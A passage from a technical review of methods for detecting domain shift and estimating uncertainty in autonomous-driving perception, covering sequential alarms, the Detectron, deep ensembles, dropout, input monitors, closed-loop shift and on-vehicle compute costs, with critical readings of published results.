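Here μ₀ is the average score in the home domain and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit h. For example, if μ₀ is 0.10, k is 0.02 and h is 0.30, a lasting rise in scores to 0.16 adds 0.04 to S per frame, and S passes the limit at the eighth frame. A single frame with a score of 0.30 adds 0.18, which S loses over the next nine normal frames. A lasting rise to 0.11 never triggers the alarm, because the increase of 0.01 is smaller than the allowance.

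A higher h means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The textbook tables for choosing h assume independent observations, so here too it is better to set h by replaying whole drives.

CUSUM on uncertainty scores still detects only a change in the scores. Podkopaev and Ramdas test accuracy itself, for which they need labels from the new domain. Their alarm goes off when

Lₜ > U + ε

where U is an upper bound on the error rate in the home domain, Lₜ is a lower bound on the average error rate in use after t labelled examples, and ε is the increase that the engineers will tolerate. If U is 10% and ε is 5 points, the alarm waits until Lₜ exceeds 15%. The lower bound is valid at every t simultaneously, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit.

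This guarantee holds even if the new domain keeps changing, but it requires independent observations, which rules out consecutive video frames. The labels may arrive late. A carmaker could have people label a random sample of frames from its fleet and learn within days that accuracy had dropped, but that would not help a car entering a snowstorm. According to *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected detection delay is shorter when the model's loss rises more.

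### How many alarms are true?

Even a good alarm can be wrong most of the time if shifts are rare. Suppose that 1% of driving minutes are shifted, and that the alarm catches 90% of these but also goes off in 5% of the others. In 10,000 minutes:

| | Minutes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 100 | 90 |
| Not shifted | 9,900 | 495 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are true. To make half of them true, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.9% without missing any more shifts. Catching all the shifts instead of 90% would raise the share of true alarms only to 17%.

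The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often the car meets shifted conditions. If 30% of the minutes are shifted, as they might be in the first winter after a summer launch, the same alarm is right 89% of the times it sounds. An alarm that is right only 15% of the times it sounds is too unreliable to stop the car, but it may be good enough to select recordings for engineers to review.

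### Estimating harm without labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas for cases where no new labels are available. They train a second model to predict the original model's errors, then use labelled data from the home domain to choose a cut-off for predicted error above which most cases have large actual errors. During deployment, they raise an alarm if the share of cases above the cut-off rises significantly. They point out that any number correlated with error could replace the second model's predictions, so disagreement is a candidate.

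On four sets of tabular data with artificial shifts, this method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Tracking only the average predicted error detected 67% of them, and 41% of its alarms were false.

The guarantee against false alarms depends on the assumption that cases with high scores but small errors do not become more common. Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held only about half the time, although the violations were usually tiny. It is a strong assumption for driving, because a change of scenery that makes an ensemble's members disagree without making the ensemble wrong would violate it.

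### The Detectron

An ordinary ensemble reveals a shift only if random training happens to produce models that disagree on the shifted data. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces the Detectron, a method that trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on the training data and disagree with it on the new data. If they can easily do both, the training data do not determine the right answers for the new images, and the deployed model's answers on those images are suspect.

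The procedure is:

1. Collect a small batch of unlabelled images from the new domain, say 50.
2. Copy the deployed classifier f and train the copy further, using the usual loss on the labelled training data and a disagreement loss on the batch. Stop if accuracy on held-out home data falls by more than 5%.
3. Remove the images on which the copy now disagrees with f, and train another copy on the rest. Use up to five copies.
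4. Calculate the share of the batch on which at least one copy disagreed with f.
5. Compare this share with the results of 100 earlier runs on batches of the same size from the home domain. Raise the alarm if it is above their 95th percentile.

For N classes, the disagreement loss on an image x is

−(1/(N − 1)) Σ log p(c), summed over every class c except f(x)

where p(c) is the copy's probability for class c. Say that f labels an image "road" and that the other classes are "sidewalk" and "grass". If the copy gives them probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, its loss is 4.6. If it gives zero to "road" and half to each of the others, the loss falls to 0.69, the minimum.

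Each new image has a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is the size of the batch. For a batch of 50, disagreeing on every image counts for 50/51, slightly less than getting one more training example right, so agreement on the training data takes priority.

Ginsberg and colleagues compared the Detectron with ordinary deep ensembles on two shifts known to reduce accuracy. One was from CIFAR-10 to newly collected photographs of the same classes, and the other was from tissue images from some hospitals to images from another. The table shows how often each method detected the shift, with false alarms limited to 5%.

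| Method | Photographs, 10 images | Photographs, 50 images | Tissue, 10 images | Tissue, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, disagreement | 23% | 74% | 10% | 13% |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% |

The tissue result shows that plain disagreement can miss a shift. The ensemble's members hardly disagreed more often on images that were demonstrably harder for them, while the Detectron detected the shift from only ten images.

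It is less clear whether the Detectron measures harm. There is some evidence that it does, because the original model tended to be wrong on the images where the copies disagreed early. But the theorem behind the method proves only that the inputs have shifted. Amoukou and colleagues describe a classifier that remains perfectly accurate after a shift. A flexible copy can still bend its decision boundary where there were no training data, disagree there and set off a false alarm.

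The result therefore depends on how flexible the classifiers are. In a two-dimensional example, Ginsberg used training data with a quadratic boundary between the classes. Linear classifiers could not disagree about either of two shifted groups of points, quadratic ones disagreed only about the distant group, and more flexible ones disagreed about both. Large networks can eventually learn to disagree on everything, including images from the home domain, so training must stop early.

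Amoukou and colleagues also tested the Detectron on health survey data. It detected 96% to 98% of the harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Their own method had only 2% to 4% false alarms but detected just 40% to 74% of the shifts. Harmless shifts can't explain all of the Detectron's false alarms, because it also raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 runs on 100 samples taken before any shift had begun. A 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 85.

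The Detectron also needs the labelled training data and a round of training for every batch, so it suits a data centre better than a car. It has so far been limited to classification, so depth estimation would need a new version. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, avoids the retraining with a method called D3M. D3M gives the network a Bayesian last layer, draws many predictions from it for each image in a batch, and records the highest rate at which any set of draws disagrees with the average prediction. It raises an alarm if this rate is above a high percentile of the rates on home data.

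With 50 images, D3M detected the shift 74% of the time in photographs and 99% of the time in tissue images. The comparison with the Detectron favors D3M, because Nguyen and colleagues allowed D3M a false alarm rate of 10%, while the Detectron's figures were measured at 5%. D3M's results also varied a lot between runs. Like other last-layer methods, it misses changes that the earlier layers filter out.

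### What each alarm needs, and what its threshold is worth

| Method | What it tests | Data from the home domain | Data from the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Unusual frame | Unlabelled, held out | One frame |
| Two-sample test | Changed stream | Unlabelled, held out | Unlabelled batch |
| CUSUM | Changed stream | Unlabelled, whole drives | Unlabelled stream |
| Error estimator | Lower accuracy, indirectly | Labelled | Unlabelled stream |
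| Detectron | Lower accuracy, indirectly | Labelled, including the training set | Unlabelled batch |
| D3M | Lower accuracy, indirectly | Labelled for training, unlabelled for the threshold | Unlabelled batch |
| Sequential test of the error rate | Lower accuracy, directly | Labelled, held out | Labelled, possibly late |

All the models also need labelled data for their original training. Only the last method measures accuracy in the new domain, while the others infer it or don't address it.

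A threshold set on data from the home domain limits false alarms only while the inputs come from that domain. Engineers can't infer from it how many shifts the alarm will catch, because they set it without data from the new domain. False alarms can also increase in a new domain where the model works just as well. For example, if engineers set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores in a quiet suburb, 7% of frames might exceed it in a busy city centre, even though the model is no less accurate there. At 10 frames a second, the number of frames above the threshold would rise from 360 to 2,520 an hour.

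One partial remedy is to create artificial shifts. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) damage labelled home images at several levels of intensity and calibrate the model's confidence separately for each level. For new images, they use the calibration from the level where the model's average confidence was closest to its confidence on the new images. A variant pools all the levels and needs no new images. Engineers could choose alarm thresholds in a similar way, using recordings with artificial fog or noise. But if a real change lowers accuracy without lowering confidence, the closest match will be the undamaged images, and the system will keep its clear-day settings.

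## What have tests on driving systems shown?

There is fairly good evidence that uncertainty scores rise with a perception network's errors on real streets. The evidence that these scores can warn of a problem before a car leaves the road comes mostly from simulators. It is unclear whether a car drives better when its planner uses the scores.

### Do the scores follow errors on real streets?

At the car parts supplier ZF and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023), in *Defensive Perception*, built a monitor for segmentation networks from Monte Carlo dropout. They tested it on BDD images in four steps:

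1. Train DeepLabV3+, a common segmentation network, on images from one condition only, either daytime or clear weather.
2. Insert a dropout layer after every convolution in the trained network.
3. Run each new image through the network five times with a dropout rate of 0.2, and record only the winning class for each pixel.
4. Turn these votes into a score for each pixel, and average the scores over the image.

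If n is the number of passes, v_c the number of votes for class c and v_max the number for the leading class, the pixel's score is

1 − exp(v_max/n) / Σ_c exp(v_c/n)

where the sum includes only classes with at least one vote. Five identical votes give 0, a split of four to one gives 0.35, and three to two gives 0.45.

The rank correlation between this score and the network's actual error was 0.77 at night, 0.68 at dawn, 0.71 in rain and 0.66 in snow. In the conditions used for training, it was 0.68 by day and 0.74 in clear weather. The score therefore ranked images by error about as well in unfamiliar conditions as in familiar ones.

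An alarm also needs a score threshold that separates shifted images from normal ones, and correlations don't show whether one exists. Suppose that day and night images both have scores between 0.01 and 0.05, and that within each group the images with larger errors have higher scores. Both correlations could be perfect, yet no threshold would separate night from day. Vogt and colleagues report only correlations for these shifts, not detection or false-alarm rates. A rank correlation reflects only the order of the scores, so correlations below 1 don't support their claim that the method tends to underestimate the error.

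Counting votes also mixes up different kinds of uncertainty. If a network gives a blurred pixel a 51% chance of being a cyclist and a 49% chance of being a pedestrian, switching off a few units can change which class it predicts. The pixel then gets a high score although it is only ambiguous, while its mutual information would stay near zero. The published heat maps fit this explanation. Scores were high along object edges by day and at night, and at night also in the sky and on badly lit road, where the image had lost information.

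The paper's claim that the method requires no modification of the deployed network is too strong. The method requires no retraining, but someone has to insert dropout layers throughout the network, which is impossible with a sealed product. Inserting them after training also weakens the Bayesian justification, because the argument that dropout approximates a posterior assumes that the network was trained with dropout. The spread of the network's predictions then shows how sensitive the network is to losing units, which may still be useful.

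The second claim is that the method guarantees the expected performance. The evidence is a test on daytime images, in which the network's error was 0.21 both without dropout and at a dropout rate of 0.4. The error rose to 0.22 at a rate of 0.5 and 0.34 at a rate of 0.9. Moderate dropout therefore did little harm in the home domain, but this result does not guarantee any level of performance at night.

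The street tests did not compare dropout with ordinary confidence, so it is also unclear how much dropout improved on it. Vogt and colleagues did compare them on handwritten digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. Accuracy fell by over 90% while confidence fell by only 14%, so the confidence values were badly misleading. Their rank correlation with the error was still about 0.84, compared with 0.93 for the dropout score.

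### Can disagreement predict that a car will leave the road?

A segmentation network can mislabel many pixels without affecting the car's path. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore tried to predict failures of the whole car in Udacity's driving simulator. Their driving network was DAVE-2, a small Nvidia design that turns a camera image directly into a steering angle. They measured disagreement as the variance of the steering angles from several networks or dropout passes.

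They trained the networks on more than 32,000 images of sunny driving. The test data contained 265 failures, in which the car left the track, from three sets of laps:

- 21 laps in extreme conditions, including night, snow, fog and combinations of these.
- 30 laps in milder rain, fog or snow.
- Sunny laps driven by deliberately faulty versions of DAVE-2.

The alarm used the highest score in each one-second window. To set its threshold, the researchers fitted a probability distribution to scores from sunny driving and chose a high percentile. They then checked whether the alarm went off one, two or three seconds before each failure.

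The table shows recall (the share of failures the alarm caught) and precision (the share of alarms that were right), averaged over the three lead times. SelfOracle and ThirdEye are older monitors. SelfOracle learns to reconstruct sunny images and measures its reconstruction error on new ones. ThirdEye uses maps of the image regions that influence the steering.

| Method | Extreme: recall / precision | Milder: recall / precision | Faulty networks: recall / precision |
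|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% / 42% | 89% / 91% | 92% / 100% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100% / 42% | 92% / 96% | 95% / 100% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 90% / 91% | 93% / 98% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 96% / 22% | 83% / 26% | 95% / 63% |
| SelfOracle | 95% / 72% | 84% / 44% | 57% / 65% |
| ThirdEye | 94% / 19% | 75% / 12% | 95% / 43% |

Ensembles were clearly better than dropout, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. Increasing the number of dropout passes from 32 to 128 did not improve precision.

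A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for the car to stop. At 30 mph, the car covered about 40 m in three seconds, a distance that earlier work in the same simulator had found sufficient to avoid a failure. Over all the tests, the ensemble of five predicted 100% of failures one second ahead, 97% two seconds ahead and 84% three seconds ahead. In the milder weather, it predicted only 70% three seconds ahead.

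According to the abstract, deep ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms. In extreme conditions, however, 58% of the alarms from the ensemble of five were false. The paper's main score, F₃, hides this because it gives recall much more weight than precision:

F₃ = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

The ensemble of five still reached an F₃ of 87% in extreme conditions, although SelfOracle did better with 92%.

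The false-alarm figures are also uncertain. Each of the three sets had only one ordinary sunny simulation, so a few windows may explain why precision rose from 42% with ten networks to 100% with fifty. Grewal and colleagues compared five threshold settings on the test failures and reported the best one for each method, but a carmaker would have to choose the threshold before seeing any failures.

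The perfect recall in extreme conditions may show that ensembles recognize snow and darkness, not that they can tell when the car is about to leave the road. The method section describes counting false alarms on sunny laps. An alarm that sounded continuously through a snowstorm would therefore count as predicting every failure in it, and no false alarms would be recorded while the car was driving well.

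The faulty networks are a better test of failure prediction because the weather on those laps was familiar. Grewal and colleagues used recordings from earlier studies and calculated the scores with their own retrained copies of DAVE-2. The ensembles had no access to the faulty network, so they probably reacted to the unusual views from a car drifting towards the edge of the track.

### Where do other signals beat ensembles?

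The ensembles in these tests had no training images of the conditions the cars encountered. But a carmaker can often record a new region cheaply even if it can't afford to label the recordings. Williams, De Martini and colleagues at Oxford (2024), in *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data*, used unlabelled recordings to train a single segmentation network to mark the pixels it would probably get wrong.

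The network represents each pixel by a list of features, and each known class by a prototype, the average of the features of its labelled pixels. A pixel counts as uncertain if its similarity to the nearest prototype is below a threshold γ. Training on the unlabelled images works like this:

1. Make two versions of each image with different crops and colours, and segment both.
2. Calculate the share of pixels that receive the same class in both versions.
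3. Set γ so that the same share of pixels counts as certain. If 70% of the pixels match, 70% should be above the threshold.
4. Train the network to label the certain pixels consistently, and leave the uncertain ones alone.

Additional losses keep the features spread out. Without such precautions, the network could achieve perfect consistency by giving every pixel the same class.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on more than 700 newly labelled images from London, the New Forest in southern England and the Scottish Highlands. The table shows the AUROC for separating misclassified pixels from correctly classified ones, with predictive entropy as the uncertainty measure for the ensemble and dropout.

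| Labelled data → test region | Ensemble of five | Dropout | Oxford method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes → London | 63.0% | 72.7% | 89.5% |
| Cityscapes → New Forest | 64.5% | 73.9% | 88.0% |
| Cityscapes → Scotland | 62.9% | 73.5% | 85.9% |
| BDD → London | 78.1% | 83.4% | 88.9% |
| BDD → New Forest | 85.4% | 84.1% | 88.2% |
| BDD → Scotland | 86.2% | 82.2% | 85.5% |

The Oxford method far outperformed the ensemble when the labelled images came from Cityscapes. When they came from BDD, which is larger and more varied, the ensemble did as well as the Oxford method in Scotland. Changing the labelled data raised the ensemble's AUROC there by 23 points, so a developer whose ensemble performs badly in a new region should first check how varied its training data are.

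Mutual information generally did worse than predictive entropy for the ensembles. In London, with Cityscapes labels, it reached 55.1%, close to chance. Mutual information removes the uncertainty that all the members share, but a score for catching errors should respond to that uncertainty too.

The Oxford method needs unlabelled images from the region where the car will drive, and the team trained a separate model for each region. For the New Forest and Scottish results in the table, they trained first on unlabelled London images and then on images from the target region. Without the London stage, the AUROC in Scotland with Cityscapes labels was 77.6%, only slightly better than dropout. When they used Cityscapes images in place of the unlabelled regional ones, it fell to 66.9%, worse than dropout.

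There is some evidence that the method also works on images from outside the regions in its training data. On WildDash, a collection of driving images from around the world in many kinds of weather, the model trained on Scottish recordings reached 85.2%, compared with 80.3% for the best alternative, an ensemble of five. The method's weakness is that it uses consistency as a substitute for accuracy, so if the network gives a strange object the same wrong class in both versions of an image, training makes it more confident in the mistake.

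The rest of an image can also still be hard to use after uncertain pixels are marked. In Scotland, with Cityscapes labels and the threshold that correctly classified the most pixels as reliable or unreliable, 43% of all pixels were both correct and certain, compared with 17.5% for the ensemble of five.

A monitor can also check whether an input image resembles the perception network's training images, without examining the network itself. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, did this with vision foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on huge, varied image collections. The foundation model turns each image into a list of features, and a second model estimates the distribution of these features across the perception network's training images. New images whose features are improbable under this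 distribution count as unfamiliar.

The monitor is even more model-agnostic than a mixed ensemble because it doesn't use the perception network's outputs. It requires the images used to train the network, but not their labels, and a few familiar and unfamiliar examples to set the threshold.

The best monitor combined Grounding DINO, a foundation model that finds objects from text descriptions, with a normalizing flow. The flow is a network that reversibly maps the model's features to a standard Gaussian, which makes their probability density easy to calculate. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the monitor wrongly accepted 2% of the night images in ACDC, 4% of the snow images, 8% of the fog images and 35% of the rain images. It made almost no errors on artificial images with drops on the lens, but rain that only changed the street was harder to detect.

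On Cityscapes images with thick artificial fog, the monitor's AUROC was 100%, compared with 64% for the entropy of a single segmentation network. However, GradNorm, which uses the segmentation network's gradients, reached 98%. The published comparison doesn't include deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout, so it doesn't show that foundation models beat those methods.

The results from India show the main limitation of checking only the input. At the 95% setting, the monitor flagged essentially every image in the Indian Driving Dataset as unfamiliar, so a car using it in Delhi would receive a constant warning that gives little information about which streets are dangerous. A segmentation network trained on Cityscapes scored an mIoU of 43.6% on these images, which rose to 49.4% when Keser and colleagues kept only the quarter that the monitor rated most familiar. The monitor identified the new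 domain almost perfectly, but its ranking of the images was only a modest guide to where the network would do well.

### Does acting on uncertainty improve driving?

Even a perfect uncertainty score helps only if the car can use it well. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving a driving agent exact information about errors in its perception. They trained the agent in the CARLA simulator by reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour. The agent controlled only the accelerator and brake, and had to drive 150 m along a straight road as fast as possible behind two cars that braked repeatedly.

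Each agent received a simplified overhead map of the road. The researchers simulated perception failures by deleting cars from this map for short periods. One agent trained with a correct map, a second with deletions but no warning, and a third with deletions and a signal showing exactly which cars were missing. The researchers then ran 60 test drives for each condition.

| | Correct map in training | Deletions, no signal | Deletions, with signal |
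|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, correct map | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| Finished, occasional deletions | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| Share of actions that were braking, occasional deletions | 22% | 70% | 57% |
| Average gap to the car ahead, occasional deletions | 22.7 m | 38.4 m | 29.4 m |

The second agent learned to drive defensively all the time, while the third was cautious mainly when the signal indicated a problem. Grabowsky and colleagues describe the third agent's behavior as better adaptation. With occasional deletions, the third agent covered about a third more distance per time step, but it finished only 33% of its drives, compared with 58% for the agent without the signal.

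The reward may explain some of this, because each metre of progress earned 3 to 5 points and a collision lost only 50, the equivalent of 10 to 17 metres. But the agent with the signal also collected 16% less reward than the one without it. An agent can always ignore extra information, so the signal can't make the best possible policy worse, and training evidently failed to find a good use for it. The paper describes one selected agent for each condition, so another round of training might produce a different ranking.

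The uncertainty signal also couldn't replace the missing information. When the car directly ahead was missing from the agent's input for a whole drive, the agent without the signal finished at most 10% of its drives, and the agent with it finished at most 2%. A real ensemble would help even less, because it estimates uncertainty imperfectly and can't identify which car it has missed.

The choice of response is just as important. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, studied a system that predicts where the nearest road user will go, plans a path and then controls the car. The uncertainty comes from this prediction and not from perception, but a planner faces the same choice in both cases. It normally picks the path with the lowest sum of costs for collision risk, distance from the goal, leaving the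 lane and abrupt control. With uncertainty σ between 0 and 1, they tried two changes:

- **Wider margin:** multiply the collision cost by exp(ασ), where α is a constant, so that the car keeps farther away when the prediction is uncertain.
- **Lane keeping:** multiply the collision and goal costs by σ, and divide the lane and control costs by 1 − σ.

They also tried two measures of σ. One measures the spread around the most likely path, and the other measures doubt about which of several paths the road user would take. The table gives costs relative to a system that knew the true future, so lower is better. The overall cost is the normal sum, and the safety cost falls as the smallest distance to another road user grows. "Tolerated errors" is the share of artificial input errors for which a cost stayed below a set limit.

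| Design | Overall cost | Tolerated errors, overall | Safety cost | Tolerated errors, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 1.44 | 9.2% | 0.46 | 3.6% |
| Path spread, wider margin | −0.76 | 0% | 0.38 | 3.6% |
| Path spread, lane keeping | −0.49 | 100% | 7.77 | 0% |
| Doubt between paths, wider margin | 2.90 | 8.4% | −2.63 | 7.3% |
| Doubt between paths, lane keeping | −0.19 | 100% | 8.28 | 0% |

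No design was best on every measure. The lane-keeping designs tolerated every input error when judged by overall cost, but they had by far the worst safety costs. This may be because their formula gives avoiding a collision a weight of σ(1 − σ) relative to staying in the lane. That weight is never more than a quarter of its normal value and falls to zero when the prediction is completely certain. The wider margin worked better for safety when σ measured doubt between paths, but its overall cost was twice that of the system without uncertainty.

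Deglurkar and colleagues also show that the module that uses an object detector's output can make up for the detector's poor calibration. Suppose that the detector's confidence is well calibrated for 90% of objects and badly calibrated for 10%. If the next module fails on 1% of the first group and 30% of the second, the total failure rate is 0.9% + 3% = 3.9%. Reducing that module's failure rate on the second group to 10% would lower the total to 1.9%, with no change to the detector. In their tests on a system that warns pilots of vehicles on the runway, two object trackers that used the average and spread of recent confidence scores handled poor calibration better than one that used each score unadjusted.

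In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for a real autonomous racing car. It sorts the track ahead into seven layouts, from straight to a hard left or right, and the car's control software reduces the requested speed when the classifier is uncertain. They chose a random-set network, which can assign belief to a group of classes, such as "medium or hard left", without dividing that belief among the classes.

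A random-set network correctly classified 75.5% of 184 test images, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary network and 56.5% for a Bayesian network using a version of the Laplace approximation. The Bayesian network mainly had trouble classifying how sharp turns were. With only three classes (left, right and straight), it scored 82.6%, slightly above the ordinary network's 81.1%. The random-set network also separated normal images most clearly from 268 deliberately confusing ones, such as tracks with fallen cones. The comparison did not include a deep ensemble, and the dataset was small.

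### Closed-loop shift

A car that slows down when its perception system's estimated uncertainty is high changes the images its cameras record next. It approaches junctions at a different speed, leaves a larger gap to the car ahead and gives other drivers more room to cut in. This change in a perception system's inputs, caused by the vehicle's own decisions, is called closed-loop shift.

In CARLA, with a correct map, the agent trained without deletions kept an average gap of 23.0 m to the car ahead, while the defensive agent kept 29.2 m. At the wider gap, the car ahead would look about a fifth smaller in a camera image. If the perception network had learned from recordings with shorter gaps, its uncertainty might rise, which would slow the car further and widen the gap again.

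This is a problem for calibration. Suppose engineers use recordings of drives with the current software to choose an uncertainty threshold or a safety margin. Once they install it, the car drives differently, so the recordings no longer represent the conditions the car encounters. New recordings would reflect the new behaviour, but recalibrating on them could change it again.

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem for a walking robot that steers around furniture indoors. They start with a pretrained detector and a set of calibration rooms, for example 400, where they know the position of every obstacle. For each room, they find how much the detector's boxes must grow to cover all the obstacles from every sampled position, including positions the current planner would never choose. They then pick an enlargement that is enough for most of the rooms.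 If the robot may miss an obstacle in at most 10% of new rooms, the enlargement must be enough for at least 360 of the 400, plus a few more to allow for chance.

The enlargement works from every sampled position, so it remains valid if the planner changes. In 100 new simulated rooms, the share of runs with a missed obstacle stayed below the chosen limit. Another method, calibrated on the average over rooms and positions, exceeded the limit at every setting.

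Closed-loop shift may not be the only reason the rival failed. The test counted a run as a failure if the robot missed an obstacle at any moment, and an average miss rate over positions doesn't limit the chance of that. If the robot misses an obstacle in 2% of views and takes 50 independent views on its way, the chance of at least one miss is 64%, even if its route never changes.

The guarantee assumes that obstacles stand still, that the robot knows its own position, and that new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. These assumptions rarely hold on a road. The method therefore protects against unfamiliar viewpoints but not against an unfamiliar domain such as snow. Covering the worst position would also be much harder in traffic, where the view depends on what other road users are doing.

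Engineers can still look for closed-loop shift by running the car in a simulator with the alarm connected to the controls. Replaying recorded drives can't reveal it, because the images stay the same whatever the alarm does. The Udacity results share this limitation because no alarm slowed the car in those tests. A false-alarm rate measured on recordings reflects how the car drove in those recordings, so engineers should measure it again after connecting the alarm to the brakes.

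## Can these methods run in real time on a vehicle?

An ensemble of five full-sized networks is often too slow for a vehicle's computer, but versions that need less computation can process frames as fast as a camera captures them. They share parts of the network between members, run different members on successive frames, or replace the ensemble with one network that estimates its own uncertainty. These changes usually make the predictions less independent, so disagreement between them is less informative.

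### What the plain methods cost

The costs depend on M, the number of ensemble members or dropout passes:

| Method | Training runs | Sets of weights | Passes per frame | Passes per second, M = 5, 30 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | M | 150 |
| Deep ensemble | M | M | M | 150 |

At 30 frames a second, a new image arrives every 33.3 milliseconds. If the five networks in an ensemble run one after another, each has 6.7 milliseconds to process the image. A chip with enough spare capacity could run them side by side, but it would still do five times as many calculations as it would for one network. The extra training is easier to accept because it happens in a data centre before the software reaches the car.

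*UfM* (Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, 2026) measured these costs on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots and vehicles. The paper's depth network took 27 ms and 138 MB to process an image of only 224 × 224 pixels, so a single copy just fits into the time between frames. Five copies would need about 135 ms and 690 MB, which is fast enough for only seven frames a second. Five copies of FastDepth, a lightweight network that took 12 ms, would still need 60 ms.

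Energy is also a constraint. In an ensemble of ten, the nine additional depth networks used 1.86 joules per image. At 30 images a second, they would draw 56 watts, but the computer was running in a 30-watt mode. Ten dropout passes used almost the same energy but hardly any extra memory. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, a 2025 work on embedded computers, describes dropout as practical but notes that the extra passes can be a significant burden.

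A domain-shift alarm doesn't need to run the full ensemble on every frame. At 30 frames a second, a car could run one of five members on every frame and the other four once a second, which takes 34 passes a second instead of 150. That should be enough to detect snow, but it could miss an object that is visible for half a second. The car would still need room to store all five networks and enough time to run them all once a second.

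### Sharing parts of the network

A packed ensemble fits several small networks into one. *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (Laurent, Lafage and colleagues, 2022) divides the channels of every layer into M groups and removes all connections between groups. Each group works as a separate network, but the hardware processes them all in one pass.

Take a convolutional layer with C input channels, C′ output channels and filters of s × s pixels. It normally has C C′ s² weights. The packed version has

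M × (αC/M) × (αC′/M) × s² = (α²/M) C C′ s²

where α is a setting that widens the groups to make up for their lost capacity. For example, a layer with 64 channels in, 64 out and 3 × 3 filters has 36,864 weights. With M = 4 and α = 2, it becomes four layers of 32 channels with 9,216 weights each, which is the same total. With α = M, every member is as large as the original network and nothing is saved.

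The drawback is that each member is a weaker network. On CIFAR-10, a packed ensemble based on ResNet-50, a common image network, classified 95.9% of images correctly, compared with 96.0% for a deep ensemble of four, and needed about a fifth of the calculations. On the harder CIFAR-100, with the smaller ResNet-18, the packed ensemble scored 76.4% and the deep ensemble 78.2%. Laurent and colleagues suggest that ResNet-18 has too little capacity to divide among the members. They also found that hardware runs grouped layers less efficiently than expected from the number of calculations.

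The later results on driving images are less encouraging. On MUAD, Lafage and colleagues measured an mIoU of 71.9% for a packed ensemble, compared with 71.6% for a single network and 74.9% for the deep ensemble. The packed ensemble's AUROC for unfamiliar pixels was 82.6%, about halfway between the other two. They suspect that its members were too small and suggest raising α to 3, which would more than double the number of weights. With an image transformer on ImageNet, the packed ensemble classified 79.2% of images correctly, compared with 80.7% for the single model, which was also better at detecting unfamiliar images.

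GroupEnsemble, which Yang and colleagues developed at Mercedes-Benz and two German universities, shares much more of the network. It works with detection transformers, in which an encoder turns the image into features and a decoder combines these features with a set of learned vectors called object queries. Each query yields one candidate box with a class and a confidence.

One way to speed up the training of such detectors is to give them several groups of queries, each starting from different random values. Engineers normally keep one group and discard the rest. GroupEnsemble keeps all five:

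1. Run the encoder once.
2. Pass all five groups through the decoder together, with a mask that stops queries in different groups from influencing each other.
3. Match boxes that have the same class and overlap strongly.
4. Average the matched boxes, and use their spread as the uncertainty about position.
5. Multiply the highest confidence among them by the share of groups that found the object.

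If three of the five groups find a car and their highest confidence is 0.9, the final confidence is 0.54.

The table compares GroupEnsemble with other methods on Cityscapes and on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds artificial fog that limits visibility to 150 m. Probabilistic detection quality (PDQ) measures how well a detector finds objects and how realistic its uncertainties about their class and position are, so higher is better.

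| Method | PDQ, clear / fog | Calibration error, clear / fog | mAP, clear / fog | Decoder time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector | 9.4 / 9.5 | 11.8 / 17.1 | 37.8 / 26.1 | 10.7 ms |
| Dropout, 5 samples | 18.9 / 17.7 | 10.9 / 14.6 | 38.5 / 26.4 | 18.4 ms |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 19.3 / 17.5 | 9.8 / 12.1 | 38.8 / 26.4 | 53.4 ms |
| GroupEnsemble | 18.8 / 17.2 | 10.4 / 14.4 | 38.7 / 26.2 | 18.4 ms |
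| GroupEnsemble with dropout | 21.4 / 19.1 | 10.4 / 14.0 | 39.2 / 26.6 | 18.4 ms |

GroupEnsemble alone was no better than dropout overall. The two were equally fast because Yang and colleagues also ran the dropout samples through the decoder together. Combining them gave the best PDQ and accuracy. The deep ensemble had the best calibration, and its lead over GroupEnsemble grew from 0.6 points in clear weather to 2.3 in fog. This is probably the most important difference in the table for a system that must handle a new domain.

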